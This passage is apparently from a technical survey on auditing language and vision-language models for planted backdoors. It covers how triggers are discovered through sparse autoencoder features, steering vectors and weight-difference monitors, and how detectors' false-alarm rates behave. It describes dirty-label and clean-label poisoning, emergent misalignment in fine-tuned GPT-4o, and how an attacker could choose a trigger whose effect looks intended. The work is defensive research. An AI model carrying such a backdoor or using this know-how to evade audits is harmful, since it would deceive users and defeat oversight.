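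Mahmoud and colleagues used a clean twin and triggered prompts to discover the features, and an auditor could produce both by planting the backdoor themselves. The harder problem is that the backdoors had different triggers, so a feature they share can't represent any one trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model from one mode of behaviour to another. Steering such a feature might show that a model has a hidden mode, but the description wouldn't include the trigger. Some of the shift may also come from fine-tuning itself, since the poisoned models had been fine-tuned and the clean base model had not.

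Antoun and colleagues saw something similar within a single 8-billion-parameter model, where 13 of 27 layers had at least one feature that detected both the French and the German trigger. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such features.

### Why defences that work on one backdoor fail on another

How the attacker poisoned the data also affects whether a separate trigger feature exists. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to, say, sports articles and relabels them as business news. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to articles that are already business news, so every label is correct and the model learns to associate the trigger with business news.

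*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B against dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. Two of them, BEEAR and CRoW, cut the average success rate of dirty-label backdoors to about 17% and 16%, but left clean-label ones at around 90%. RepGuard cut the rate for clean-label backdoors to 31%, but left dirty-label ones at 92%.

To find out why, the study ran clean and poisoned models on inputs with and without the trigger, then sorted the 60 features that contributed most to the attacker's label by type. The table shows one example of each type, with its average strength in the four conditions. The last two columns show how many of the 60 features were of that type, as a range across three kinds of trigger. All figures are for news classification with Gemma-2-9B and a public dictionary of about 131,000 features.

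| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Dirty-label count | Clean-label count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

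Dirty-label backdoors mostly use interaction features, which barely activate until a poisoned model receives its trigger. Clean-label backdoors rely more on mixed features, which the model also uses for ordinary inputs. According to the study, BEEAR and CRoW search for a separable backdoor component and fail when there isn't one. This explanation fits the feature counts, but the study didn't vary the mix of features to test whether the defences' success changed with it.

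It did show that the features matter. Resetting suspicious features to their values in the public base model cut the success of both kinds of attack to 28% or less in every setting, and usually below 10%. The researchers chose the features without using the trigger or the target, by comparing a small clean sample with incoming inputs that had to include some triggered ones. They reported the lowest success rate they could reach without much loss of accuracy, but an auditor who doesn't know the attack can't measure that rate.

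Interaction features would be the best candidates for steering. A mixed feature that has a strength of 28 on ordinary text would probably produce an ordinary description. The study ranked features by how strongly they push towards the attacker's label, so steering even the interaction features may produce descriptions of the target rather than the trigger.

### Attacked images in a vision-language model

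*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* introduces SAEgis, the closest image counterpart to these experiments. SAEgis detects adversarial noise rather than backdoors, and the model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is clean. Each SAEgis dictionary has 32,768 features and was trained on 500,000 ordinary samples, so the attacks did not influence which features it contains.

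To find features that respond to attacks, SAEgis compares 800 clean pictures with 100 attacked ones. It scores each feature on each picture as

$$\max_{t}a_t\times\log\big(1+n\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the feature's strength at position $t$ and $n$ is the number of positions where it is active. The 256 features whose average score rises most under attack become the detector. The formula also suits small patches. Section 3 gave the example of a feature with a strength of 20 at 16 positions, which ranks below one with a strength of 1 at all 576 positions if the auditor averages over the picture. Here the first scores 57 and the second 6.

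SAEgis loses this advantage in the next step, where it flags a picture if the average number of these features active per position exceeds a threshold. A patch at 16 positions would barely change that average.

SAEgis, using three layers together, reached an average $F_1$ of 97% on the kind of pictures it had selected features from and 94% on other kinds. A simpler detector that used the raw activations at the same layers got 98% and 82%, so the dictionary helped mainly when the type of picture changed. But false alarms on clean pictures also increased when the type changed. The threshold should have flagged about 2% of clean pictures, but SAEgis flagged about 22 of 100 clean everyday photographs in one test where it had selected its features on medical images.

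The best layer depended on the attack. In one test, SAEgis selected features using an older attack and was then tested on a newer one with the same set of photographs. The dictionary in the projection layer detected 35% of the attacked pictures, the one in the first block of the vision encoder detected 91%, and all three layers together detected 99%. An auditor who doesn't know the type of trigger has good reason to train dictionaries at several depths, including very early ones.

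SAEgis needs examples of attacked pictures, though ten were enough for an $F_1$ of about 80%. Attacked pictures could not be detected without examples by looking for a large reconstruction error from the dictionary, because the error was almost the same for clean and attacked pictures.

### Dictionaries inside the language model

If the attacker froze the encoder and poisoned the language model, the auditor needs a dictionary trained on the language model's activations at both image and text positions. Two studies have built such dictionaries for clean LLaVA-type models.

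Rajaram and colleagues trained five sparse dictionaries for LLaVA-NeXT 7B on 1.2 million captioned pictures, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, each with about 32,000 features. When they replaced the activations at the image positions with a dictionary's reconstruction, the model did only slightly worse on visual question benchmarks. When they replaced the text positions too, its accuracy fell almost to chance. They attribute this drop to the training data, which contained captions and simple instructions but not the multiple-choice questions in the benchmarks. If a change in question format breaks the reconstruction, a dictionary trained on captions is unlikely to capture a trigger that depends on unusual wording in the question.

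Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training their dictionary on the same data used to instruction-tune their model, an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. Doing the same with a poisoned model would put the trigger in the dictionary's training data. But an auditor who receives only the finished model doesn't have that data, and an auditor who has it could search it for poison directly.

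When Zhang and colleagues had a larger model describe features from the pictures that activated them most, the descriptions fitted better at deeper layers, with the overlap score rising from 0.30 at layer 8 to 0.40 at layer 32. But steering worked better at early layers in Rajaram and colleagues' experiments (Section 3). Zhang and colleagues could still change the model's answers from layer 25, but in their experiments on emotions they steered every position, including the text. An auditor who wants to steer only the image should therefore choose an early layer, where features may be harder to describe.

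Colours and textures may be especially hard. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, descriptions of scenes had a CLIP score of 24.4, compared with 18.1 for random pictures. Textures scored 20.9 against 18.4, and colours 20.3 against 19.6. A noise patch is closer to a texture than to a scene. But human judges found 80% of the texture descriptions correct, so CLIP scores may be a poor measure of their accuracy.

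An auditor can check whether a dictionary contains a candidate trigger without having any triggered pictures. Rajaram and colleagues tested whether a dictionary contains a given vector by searching for the smallest set of features whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction. The vectors that turn one kind of object into another needed fewer than 100 features, while random vectors were much harder to rebuild. An auditor could run the same test on a vector recovered by trigger inversion, provided the inversion was run at the dictionary's layer. If a few features are enough, the auditor can steer those first. If it takes hundreds, steering single features is unlikely to produce a description of the trigger, and the auditor could steer the recovered vector instead.

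## Picking out suspect features and confirming them

If the dictionary contains the trigger, its description is one of thousands and may look ordinary, because vision encoders represent red balloons and brass keys whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. An auditor can rank features by how strongly they push the model towards a suspected target behaviour, or by how much they differ between the suspect model and a clean reference model. The top-ranked features still need testing on real inputs. Most of the evidence on ranking comes from language models.

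An auditor who has received a complaint could search the feature descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues searched the features of Gemma 3's vision encoder by meaning and found ones for depth and perspective. The same kind of search for "banana" would find the target, but the auditor wants to know what in the picture causes it.

### Ranking by effect on the target behaviour

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), using the text-only Llama 3.1 8B models mentioned in Section 3. The auditor knows each model's fixed reply but not the topic that triggers it. The last two columns show how often each of the three models gave its fixed reply on 100 new prompts of each kind.

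| Trigger | Fixed reply | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

They trained only the second half of each network, so the early layers did not change and a public dictionary for an early layer of the original model still fitted. A real attacker could change the early layers too.

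Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, uses only clean prompts. For a prompt $x$ with token positions $T$, it computes

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,y\big),$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $y$ is the backdoor's reply. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model is likely to give that reply. The gradient therefore shows which changes to the activation would make the reply less likely, and the opposite changes make it more likely. Averaging $g(x)$ over all the prompts gives a vector $\bar v$, and the score of a feature with direction $d_i$ is $d_i\cdot\bar v$. The most negative scores belong to the features that would do most to bring out the reply.

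With the three-feature dictionary from Section 1, suppose $\bar v=(-3,-4)$. The directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ score $-3$, $-4$ and $-5$, so the third feature ranks first because its score is the most negative. The other two also have strongly negative scores because they point partly in the same direction as the third, which is one reason real rankings contain related and partly related features. One backward pass per prompt scores the whole dictionary, whereas steering needs a separate run for every feature.

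On the fruit model, the top two features were about fruit and agricultural harvests. Qin and colleagues got the same result when they supplied only the words "I won't answer", so the auditor may not need the full reply.

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can miss part of a joint trigger. Suppose the model's tendency to give the reply is proportional to $s\times f$, where $s$ is the strength of a snow feature and $f$ that of a fruit feature. The gradient with respect to $f$ is then proportional to $s$, which is zero on a prompt that doesn't mention snow. Real networks don't follow this formula exactly, and on prompts with neither topic, the top ten features included several about snow but none about fruit. The fruit features appeared when Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow. An auditor looking for a trigger split between a picture and a question could similarly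 put a suspected word in the question and rank the visual features again.

### Learning a vector that produces the reply

The alternative is to search for a larger change. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method called MELBO, which looks for a vector $\delta$ of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer $L$ as much as possible:

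$$\max_{\delta}\sum_{x}\Big(\sum_{t}\lVert h_{L,t}(x,\delta)-h_{L,t}(x,0)\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert^2=c.$$

The constants $p$ and $q$ control how the search weighs different token positions. You can run MELBO without knowing the target behaviour. From a single clean arithmetic prompt, it brought out behaviours that the researchers had planted in Qwen-1.8B, such as declaring a love of cheese. It didn't find a subtler backdoor that swapped addition and multiplication when the first two numbers were 4 and 2.

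Qin and colleagues found that this version rarely produced the planted reply and that its vectors were hard to interpret, even for the fruit model. They replaced the objective with the loss on the known reply. In their best version, they also required the vector to be a sum of a few dictionary features:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x^{(i)},\,Dw),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda_1\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

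Here $D$ holds the features' directions, $w$ holds the weights to be learned, $x^{(i)}$ are $m$ clean prompts and $y^{(i)}$ are the backdoor's replies. The last term keeps most weights at zero, so the auditor can read the result from the features that remain. For the joint trigger, the first vector had both snow and fruit features among its top three. Without the dictionary constraint, fruit ranked ninth, behind features mostly about snow and skiing.

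Hua built the astrology model and gave it to Qin, who knew only the fixed reply. After some tuning and trying several layers, Qin had a list of eight candidate features. One was about astrological signs and another about divine guidance, but the list also included medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts from different combinations of these themes, checked which ones produced the reply, and identified the trigger. Hua estimates in the comments on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* that getting from the list to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

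This is good evidence that a ranking and a quick round of testing can recover a trigger. But the astrology reply mentions pseudoscience, which is a strong hint, and the replies in the other two models name the fruit. A reader of the post asked whether the fruit features came from the trigger or from the reply, and Hua had no experiment that settled it. The closest experiment used a model that Hua's team had trained to give odd advice about chores when the prompt mentioned slow wifi while working from home. Qin found prompts that set it off, but they were complaints about a stressful finance job. The team attributed this to training that hadn't gone as planned. An auditor in the same position would find a trigger that works but be wrong about what the attacker planted.

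### Where the recovery failed

Qin and colleagues then tried cases where they had not trained in a fixed reply. They fine-tuned Llama on invented documents reporting that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The model learned to warn such people, and the task was to work back from the warning to peanuts. SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and skincare. The learned vectors made the model warn about bananas and peanut allergy, but none of their top features was about peanuts.

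They also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer. These are the moons of Mars, so a Mars feature should have ranked high. This happened at only one of the three layers they tried, where a feature for Martian minerals appeared among features for violence, biblical characters and rubbish. The learned vectors produced the two names without any recognisable Mars feature in their top ten. A similar test with "I think, therefore I am" did not lead back to Descartes.

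The moons test rules out fine-tuning as the only explanation. Qin and colleagues suggest that a fixed string may be a poor target because the model might naturally word its banana warning differently, which would also matter for image-and-text models. A forced apology suits this method, but for the car that becomes a banana, an auditor would do better to score the single word "banana" against "car" than to guess a whole sentence. Nobody has tried either approach on a poisoned vision-language model.

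### Why a working vector may not reveal the cause

A trigger sets off a chain of computation that ends in the target behaviour, and an optimiser can produce that behaviour by intervening at any point in the chain. For example, it can make Llama say "Phobos and Deimos" by raising the probability of those names, without involving the concept of Mars. In a vision-language model, a vector that makes the model report a banana may represent a banana rather than the trigger.

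There is also a mathematical reason. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how small changes in an activation alter the output, then for any vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$,

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv .$$

To a first approximation, the vectors $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect on the output, although a dictionary might describe them very differently. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with steering vectors for traits such as politeness. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This is a weak test because Mack and Turner found that random vectors usually do little more than rephrase an answer.

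Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted vectors for the same trait by two different methods. In the most extreme case, the vectors for sentiment in Llama were about 123 degrees apart, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that different directions can produce the same sentiment, or that neither vector changed it much. Either way, the algebra shows that producing the behaviour isn't enough to identify what normally causes it.

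Translating a vector into features can introduce further errors. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) points out that autoencoders learn from complete activations, which contain large components present for every input. A steering vector computed as a difference between activations lacks those components, so it is unlike the autoencoder's training data, and making the vector longer doesn't restore them. Qin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing vectors with the decoder's directions instead of passing them through the encoder, and their best method builds the vector directly from features.

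An auditor who has obtained a triggered input can ask a better question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, distinguish features that could cause an output from features that did. Their score for feature $i$ at position $t$ is

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, $a_t$ is the activation and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The first factor measures whether the feature could bring about the output, as in SAE-Attribution, and the second whether it was unusually active. If the gradient term is $-2$ for both a trigger feature and a banana feature, and a triggered picture raises the trigger feature by 10 but the banana feature by only 1, their scores are 20 and 2. On a clean picture, the trigger feature would be at about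 its usual level and score close to zero. This method therefore helps after someone has caught the backdoor in action, for example when a user's complaint includes the picture. Before that, the auditor has only the gradient.

### Ranking by difference from a clean model

With a clean reference model, an auditor can look for features that changed. OpenAI's researchers did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studied GPT-4o models that gave malicious answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice in one. They compared the average activations of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the malicious answers. They then steered each of the 1,000 features that had risen most and selected the ten that controlled the behaviour best. Steering towards these features made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers,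 and steering away from them suppressed the behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

A backdoor is harder to find this way. The malicious answers appeared on ordinary prompts, while a dormant backdoor may leave no difference to measure. The researchers also completed the first step by running the models on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, and the four most relevant features still ranked in the top 100. But if an attacker has poisoned that data, an auditor who has it also has the trigger.

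The test that steers both models would also need to change. Adding a feature for the target should produce the target behaviour even in a clean model, because any model that can represent bananas can mention them. Adding a trigger feature should produce it only in the poisoned model, since the clean one never learned the connection. The auditor should therefore look for features that produce the behaviour in the suspect model but not in the reference, and treat those that produce it in both as likely descriptions of the target.

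Features that become weaker can matter too, and a ranking that lists only increases would miss them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports several such features among the 1,000 that had weakened most. Turning them back up made the fine-tuned models behave better.

Attribution can be a better way to pick out suspect features than the size of the change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the 100 features that changed most with the 100 that scored highest on their attribution measure, in two misbehaving language models. In both, more of the attribution features could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour. But the same feature ranked first for both models, although one gave malicious answers and the other endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The researchers call this feature "provocative" because the text that activates it is mostly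 heated political argument. Steering it had a strong effect on both behaviours, but you couldn't tell from its description that one of the models had been trained on false health information.

Comparing weights gets round the problem of the dormant backdoor, because fine-tuning changes the weights whether or not the trigger ever appears. If $W'$ is a weight matrix in the suspect model and $W$ the same matrix in the reference, a singular value decomposition writes the difference as

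$$W'-W=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

and the directions with the largest $\sigma_k$ are those that changed most. *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* describes a monitor for language models based on this idea. In simulated user traffic, it caught the first use of a backdoor between 44% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, while flagging about 1% of clean inputs. It reached 100% on nine of the 13 models. The monitor still needs a triggered input to arrive, but an auditor could rank dictionary features by how closely they match the changed directions without waiting for one. Checking which matrices differ at all would also show whether the attacker left the vision encoder frozen.

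For image classifiers, a method called TextCAVs also ranks concepts by how much they differ from the same concepts in a clean model. Section 6 covers how well people did with it.

Auditors without a reference model could compare two descriptions of the same feature, one based on steering and one based on the pictures that activate it. Ferrando and colleagues found that the picture-based descriptions were more accurate when they agreed with the steering-based ones. If a trigger isn't in the picture collection, the two descriptions should disagree, so disagreement might be a warning sign. However, a mistaken description would also cause disagreement, as when one method described branches as a bird, and such cases seem to be common.

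### Testing a candidate with pictures

Steering shows that a direction inside the model has an effect. To show that an attacker could use it, the auditor has to produce the effect with a picture. A full test of one candidate could go as follows:

1. Give the description to an image generator, and check that the pictures it draws activate the feature more than random pictures do. If they don't, the description or the drawing is wrong.
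2. Insert the concept into a set of clean pictures, at a few sizes and positions, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged.
3. Ask the suspect model about these pictures and measure the attack success rate for the suspected target behaviour.
4. Repeat this with unrelated concepts of the same size in the same positions.
5. Put all the same pictures and questions to the clean reference model.

Ferrando and colleagues ran the first step on clean models as one way of scoring descriptions. No published study has run the whole sequence on a poisoned vision-language model.

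If the description is "a banana" and the auditor pastes bananas into street photographs, the model will mention bananas because they are in the picture. So the auditor should ask about something else in the picture, such as what has stopped at the intersection, and count only wrong answers. If the auditor has no suspected target, they can count how often the insertion changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and check whether the wrong answers are similar.

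A convenient summary of the last three steps is

$$\text{excess}=\big(A_{\mathrm{s}}(c)-A_{\mathrm{s}}(u)\big)-\big(A_{\mathrm{r}}(c)-A_{\mathrm{r}}(u)\big),$$

where $A$ is the success rate, the subscripts s and r stand for the suspect and reference models, $c$ is the candidate concept and $u$ is the average over unrelated ones. In the invented example below, the suspected target behaviour is a refusal to answer.

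| Inserted concept | Suspect model | Suspect, unrelated concepts | Reference model | Reference, unrelated concepts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brass key | 88% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 84 points |
| Syringe | 61% | 3% | 58% | 3% | 3 points |

The key looks like a planted trigger. The syringe doesn't, since the reference model refuses almost as often.

These comparisons need enough samples to distinguish a real effect from chance. Kumar checked a planted backdoor in a small language model by generating five pieces of database code with the trigger and five without. In one version of the model, all five triggered samples were insecure, and so were two of the other five. But the original model already wrote insecure code 53% of the time, so five out of five would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the trigger had no effect, a split at least this uneven in favour of the triggered samples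 would still occur about one time in twelve. Even with 200 pictures in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 60% is about 5 points, so the syringe's 3 points could easily be chance.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a candidate. A sentence can't specify a noise patch (Section 3), so an image generated from even a correct description of one would probably fail.

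### Real associations that nobody planted as an attack

An innocent association can pass the first four steps, as the syringe does. The feature's description is accurate, the generated pictures activate it, and inserting a syringe makes the model refuse while inserting a mug doesn't. An auditor who stopped there would report a backdoor with a 61% success rate, when the developer's safety training had only made the model cautious about drugs. Natural triggers such as the birthday cake in Section 1 would also pass these four steps.

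The reference model removes this error only if the association was there before fine-tuning. For the banana warning, the comparison would show a large excess because the original Llama doesn't connect peanut allergies with bananas. Qin and colleagues made up the finding, but a company might well produce the same pattern by fine-tuning a model on genuine new allergy advice. The test would correctly show that fine-tuning had created a conditional behaviour, but not whether anyone meant harm.

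Differences in weights can be harmless in the same way. In OLMo, a public language model, the monitor's developers found many directions related to Midjourney, an image-generation service. They couldn't confirm or rule out a backdoor. The model may simply have been trained on a lot of text about Midjourney.

A better control is a model that has gone through similar fine-tuning on data known to be clean, but few auditors will have one. Those without one have to ask the supplier what the model was meant to learn, and judge whether the behaviour makes sense. For example, it makes sense for a model to refuse when an image shows a syringe, but not when it shows a brass key. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a syringe as the trigger, so that the refusal looks intended.

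### How many innocent features an auditor would have to test

The following example uses the size of Ferrando and colleagues' dictionary for Gemma 3, but the flag rate and the testing plan are invented.

The dictionary has 8,192 features, of which about 7,690 are ever active and about 5,000 have usable descriptions. If a trigger feature is as likely as any other active feature to get a usable description, its chance of surviving this far is 65%. That is probably optimistic, since the filter relies on ordinary pictures. Suppose the ranking then flags only 0.5% of innocent features, so that

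$$5{,}000\times 0.005=25$$

of them go forward for testing, with at most a handful of features related to the trigger.

Suppose the auditor inserts each concept into 200 pictures and questions both models about each one. Testing the 25 innocent candidates takes 10,000 answers. Testing 20 unrelated concepts, which can serve as controls for every candidate, takes another 8,000. Trying three sizes triples the total to 54,000, more than six times as many answers as describing the whole dictionary took.

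Generating the 54,000 answers takes a manageable amount of computation. Ferrando and colleagues estimate the work for one answer as two operations per parameter per token. With a 7-billion-parameter model and about 700 tokens per answer, the total is about $5\times10^{17}$ operations, or an hour and a half on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. Checking the candidates by hand takes longer. If someone needs ten minutes per candidate to check the pictures and think about the result, the flagged innocent features take about four hours. At a flag rate of 5%, there would be 250 of them, which would take a full work week.

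Testing many candidates also makes a false alarm about the whole model more likely. If each innocent candidate has a 5% chance of passing the tests, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 25 passes is

$$1-0.95^{25}=0.72 .$$

A procedure that wrongly flags one harmless feature in twenty would thus flag nearly three quarters of clean models. To keep the false positive rate for models near 5%, the auditor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless candidate in 500.

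### How many accused models are poisoned

When poisoned models are rare, even a 5% false positive rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose an organisation audits 1,000 models, of which 1% are poisoned, with a procedure that detects 90% of poisoned models. These numbers are also invented.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 10 | 9 |
| Clean | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58.5 |

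The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}=\frac{9}{58.5}\approx 15\%.$$

About five out of six alarms would be for clean models, and the organisation would miss one of the ten poisoned ones. Human checking, at four hours per model, would take about two person-years.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real from 15% to only 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would increase it to about 65%. Auditing the flagged models a second time, with the original error rates, would increase it to 77% if the two audits' mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a clean model with a strong natural trigger is likely to fail both audits.

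The proportion of audited models that are poisoned matters just as much. If the organisation audits only models that have attracted specific complaints, and 20% of those are poisoned, about 82% of the alarms from the same procedure are correct. A complaint also identifies the target behaviour, which the best ranking methods need.

Few tests of backdoor detectors have included enough clean models to show that the false positive rate is low enough for screening. When a detector flags none of $n$ clean models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The detector that Ge and colleagues built for generative vision-language models flagged none of 96 clean models, so its rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, and with the 97.3% detection rate they measured, only about a quarter of flagged models would be poisoned in a collection where 1% of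 models are. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.5% would require testing about 600 clean models with no false positives.

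## Tests of whether people can name planted triggers in image classifiers

Whether an auditor reconstructs a trigger or steers towards it, someone has to recognise the result. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people recognise planted triggers, and a competition that ended in 2024 repeated the test with new methods. These experiments are the closest thing to a direct comparison of trigger inversion and readable descriptions. They used ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and produces no text, so the scores may not hold for vision-language models.

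### Twelve triggers and eight options

Casper and colleagues planted all their backdoors in one network by fine-tuning it on partly poisoned data. They used 12 of them for the main test:

- Four triggers were patches showing a smiley, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture.
- Four were styles, which redrew the whole picture to look like a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain.
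- Four were natural objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For these, the researchers edited no pictures and only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the object. The network learned, for example, to call a photograph with a fork in it a cicada.

The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the objects only 31% to 43%. Half of the patches and styles worked on just one class of picture. The green star, for instance, made the classifier label pictures of wallets as orangutans.

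The researchers then used nine methods to generate pictures meant to reveal each trigger, giving each method the target class. For each backdoor, they kept the ten best of 100 pictures from each method. They showed each method's pictures to a different group of 100 people and asked which of eight options the pictures resembled. A tenth group saw pictures from all nine methods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

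The methods differ mainly in the kinds of picture they can produce. TABOR uses trigger inversion like Neural Cleanse, with extra penalties on the reconstructed pattern. The adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels of a patch until it works in many positions on many pictures. Feature visualisation adjusts a whole picture to activate one neuron strongly. One version builds the picture from waves (Fourier), and the other uses a small network that draws smooth patterns (CPPN).

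Robust feature-level adversaries come from Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. Here the search adjusts the internal activations $z$ of an image generator $G$ instead of the pixels. In outline it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\ell\big(f(\mathrm{paste}(x,\,t(G(z+\delta)))),\,y\big)\Big]$$

over the change $\delta$, where $x$ is a random picture, $t$ is a random distortion such as resizing, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the target class. A second version, RFLA-Gen, retrains the generator itself so that it can produce many such patches. SNAFUE takes the generated patches and searches about 265,000 real images for those that the classifier represents most similarly. It then pastes the closest 300 into other pictures and keeps the ten that work best.

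The table shows the percentage of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over the triggers of each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier visualisation, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier visualisation, target class | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN visualisation, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN visualisation, target class | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
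| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversaries, original | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The nine methods combined scored highest, at 49%, and the best single method scored 47%. If a share $k$ of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess at random, the score is $k+(1-k)/8$. By that formula, a score of 49% means about 42% of people recognised the trigger, and TABOR's 18% means about 7% did.

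People can score below chance when a picture looks like one of the wrong options. Only 1% picked the fork after seeing TABOR's pictures for that trigger. Scores also varied widely between triggers. The original feature-level adversaries ranged from 1% for the jaguar style to 99% for the sandwich, so a different set of 12 triggers could easily change the order of the leading methods.

### Why the inverted triggers were hard to recognise

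TABOR can colour pixels in almost any way. Many patterns of pixels force a given output, and most of them don't look like anything recognisable. *DISTIL* (2025), a later inversion method for classifiers, makes the same criticism of pixel searches, which is that an auditor can't be sure the result is more than an adversarial perturbation. DISTIL instead uses the classifier's gradients to guide a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, from random noise towards a trigger.

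A generator narrows the search to things that look like parts of photographs. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* calls this a strong prior, meaning a strong assumption about what the trigger looks like, and calls TABOR's prior weak. The assumption was correct for the fork and sandwich triggers. It would be wrong for the noise patch in *BackdoorVLM*, and the generator would probably return a recognisable object that also forces the output.

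The test also put TABOR at a disadvantage because its developers had succeeded with triggers of a few pixels but had trouble with larger ones. The survey did not score detection, and Neural Cleanse can flag a model even if nobody recognises the pattern it reconstructs. TABOR's low score therefore shows that its pictures are poor explanations, but not that it would have missed the backdoors.

### What the inner neurons mean for steering

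The result most relevant to steering is the comparison between visualising the target class and visualising neurons inside the network. Casper and colleagues chose ten neurons for each backdoor from the layer just before the output. At that layer, the score for class $k$ is

$$\text{score}_k=b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for the class and $b_k$ is a constant. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary validation pictures and kept the ten neurons that raised the target's score most.

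With the CPPN version, people then did worse using the inner neurons (24%) than using the target class (37%). With the Fourier version, they scored 12% on both, no better than guessing. The researchers give two likely reasons. A network usually recognises something like a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so no single neuron shows it. Also, ten pictures of ten different neurons contain a lot that is unrelated to the trigger.

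The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the whole gap between the two approaches comes from three triggers: the smiley, the green star and the fork. Both approaches averaged 22% on the other nine.

The method for selecting neurons also made a trigger harder to find. Doubling $a_j$ raises the score by $w_{kj}a_j$, which is zero if the neuron is inactive on ordinary pictures. A neuron that responded only to the planted trigger would therefore never be selected, however large its weight. Steering avoids this problem because it can activate a feature that is inactive on clean pictures.

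Sparse autoencoders should help with the first problem, because they are meant to gather a pattern spread over many neurons into one feature. But they make the second problem worse, because steering every feature in a dictionary produces thousands of descriptions, while the people in this survey had only ten pictures per trigger to look at, already narrowed down by target class.

### Styles defeated every method

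No method reliably exposed a style trigger. TABOR had the highest average at 27%, but Casper and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format explains this score. TABOR's pictures for these triggers look essentially like random noise, and noise may look more like jellybeans than like the other options. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods scored 8%.

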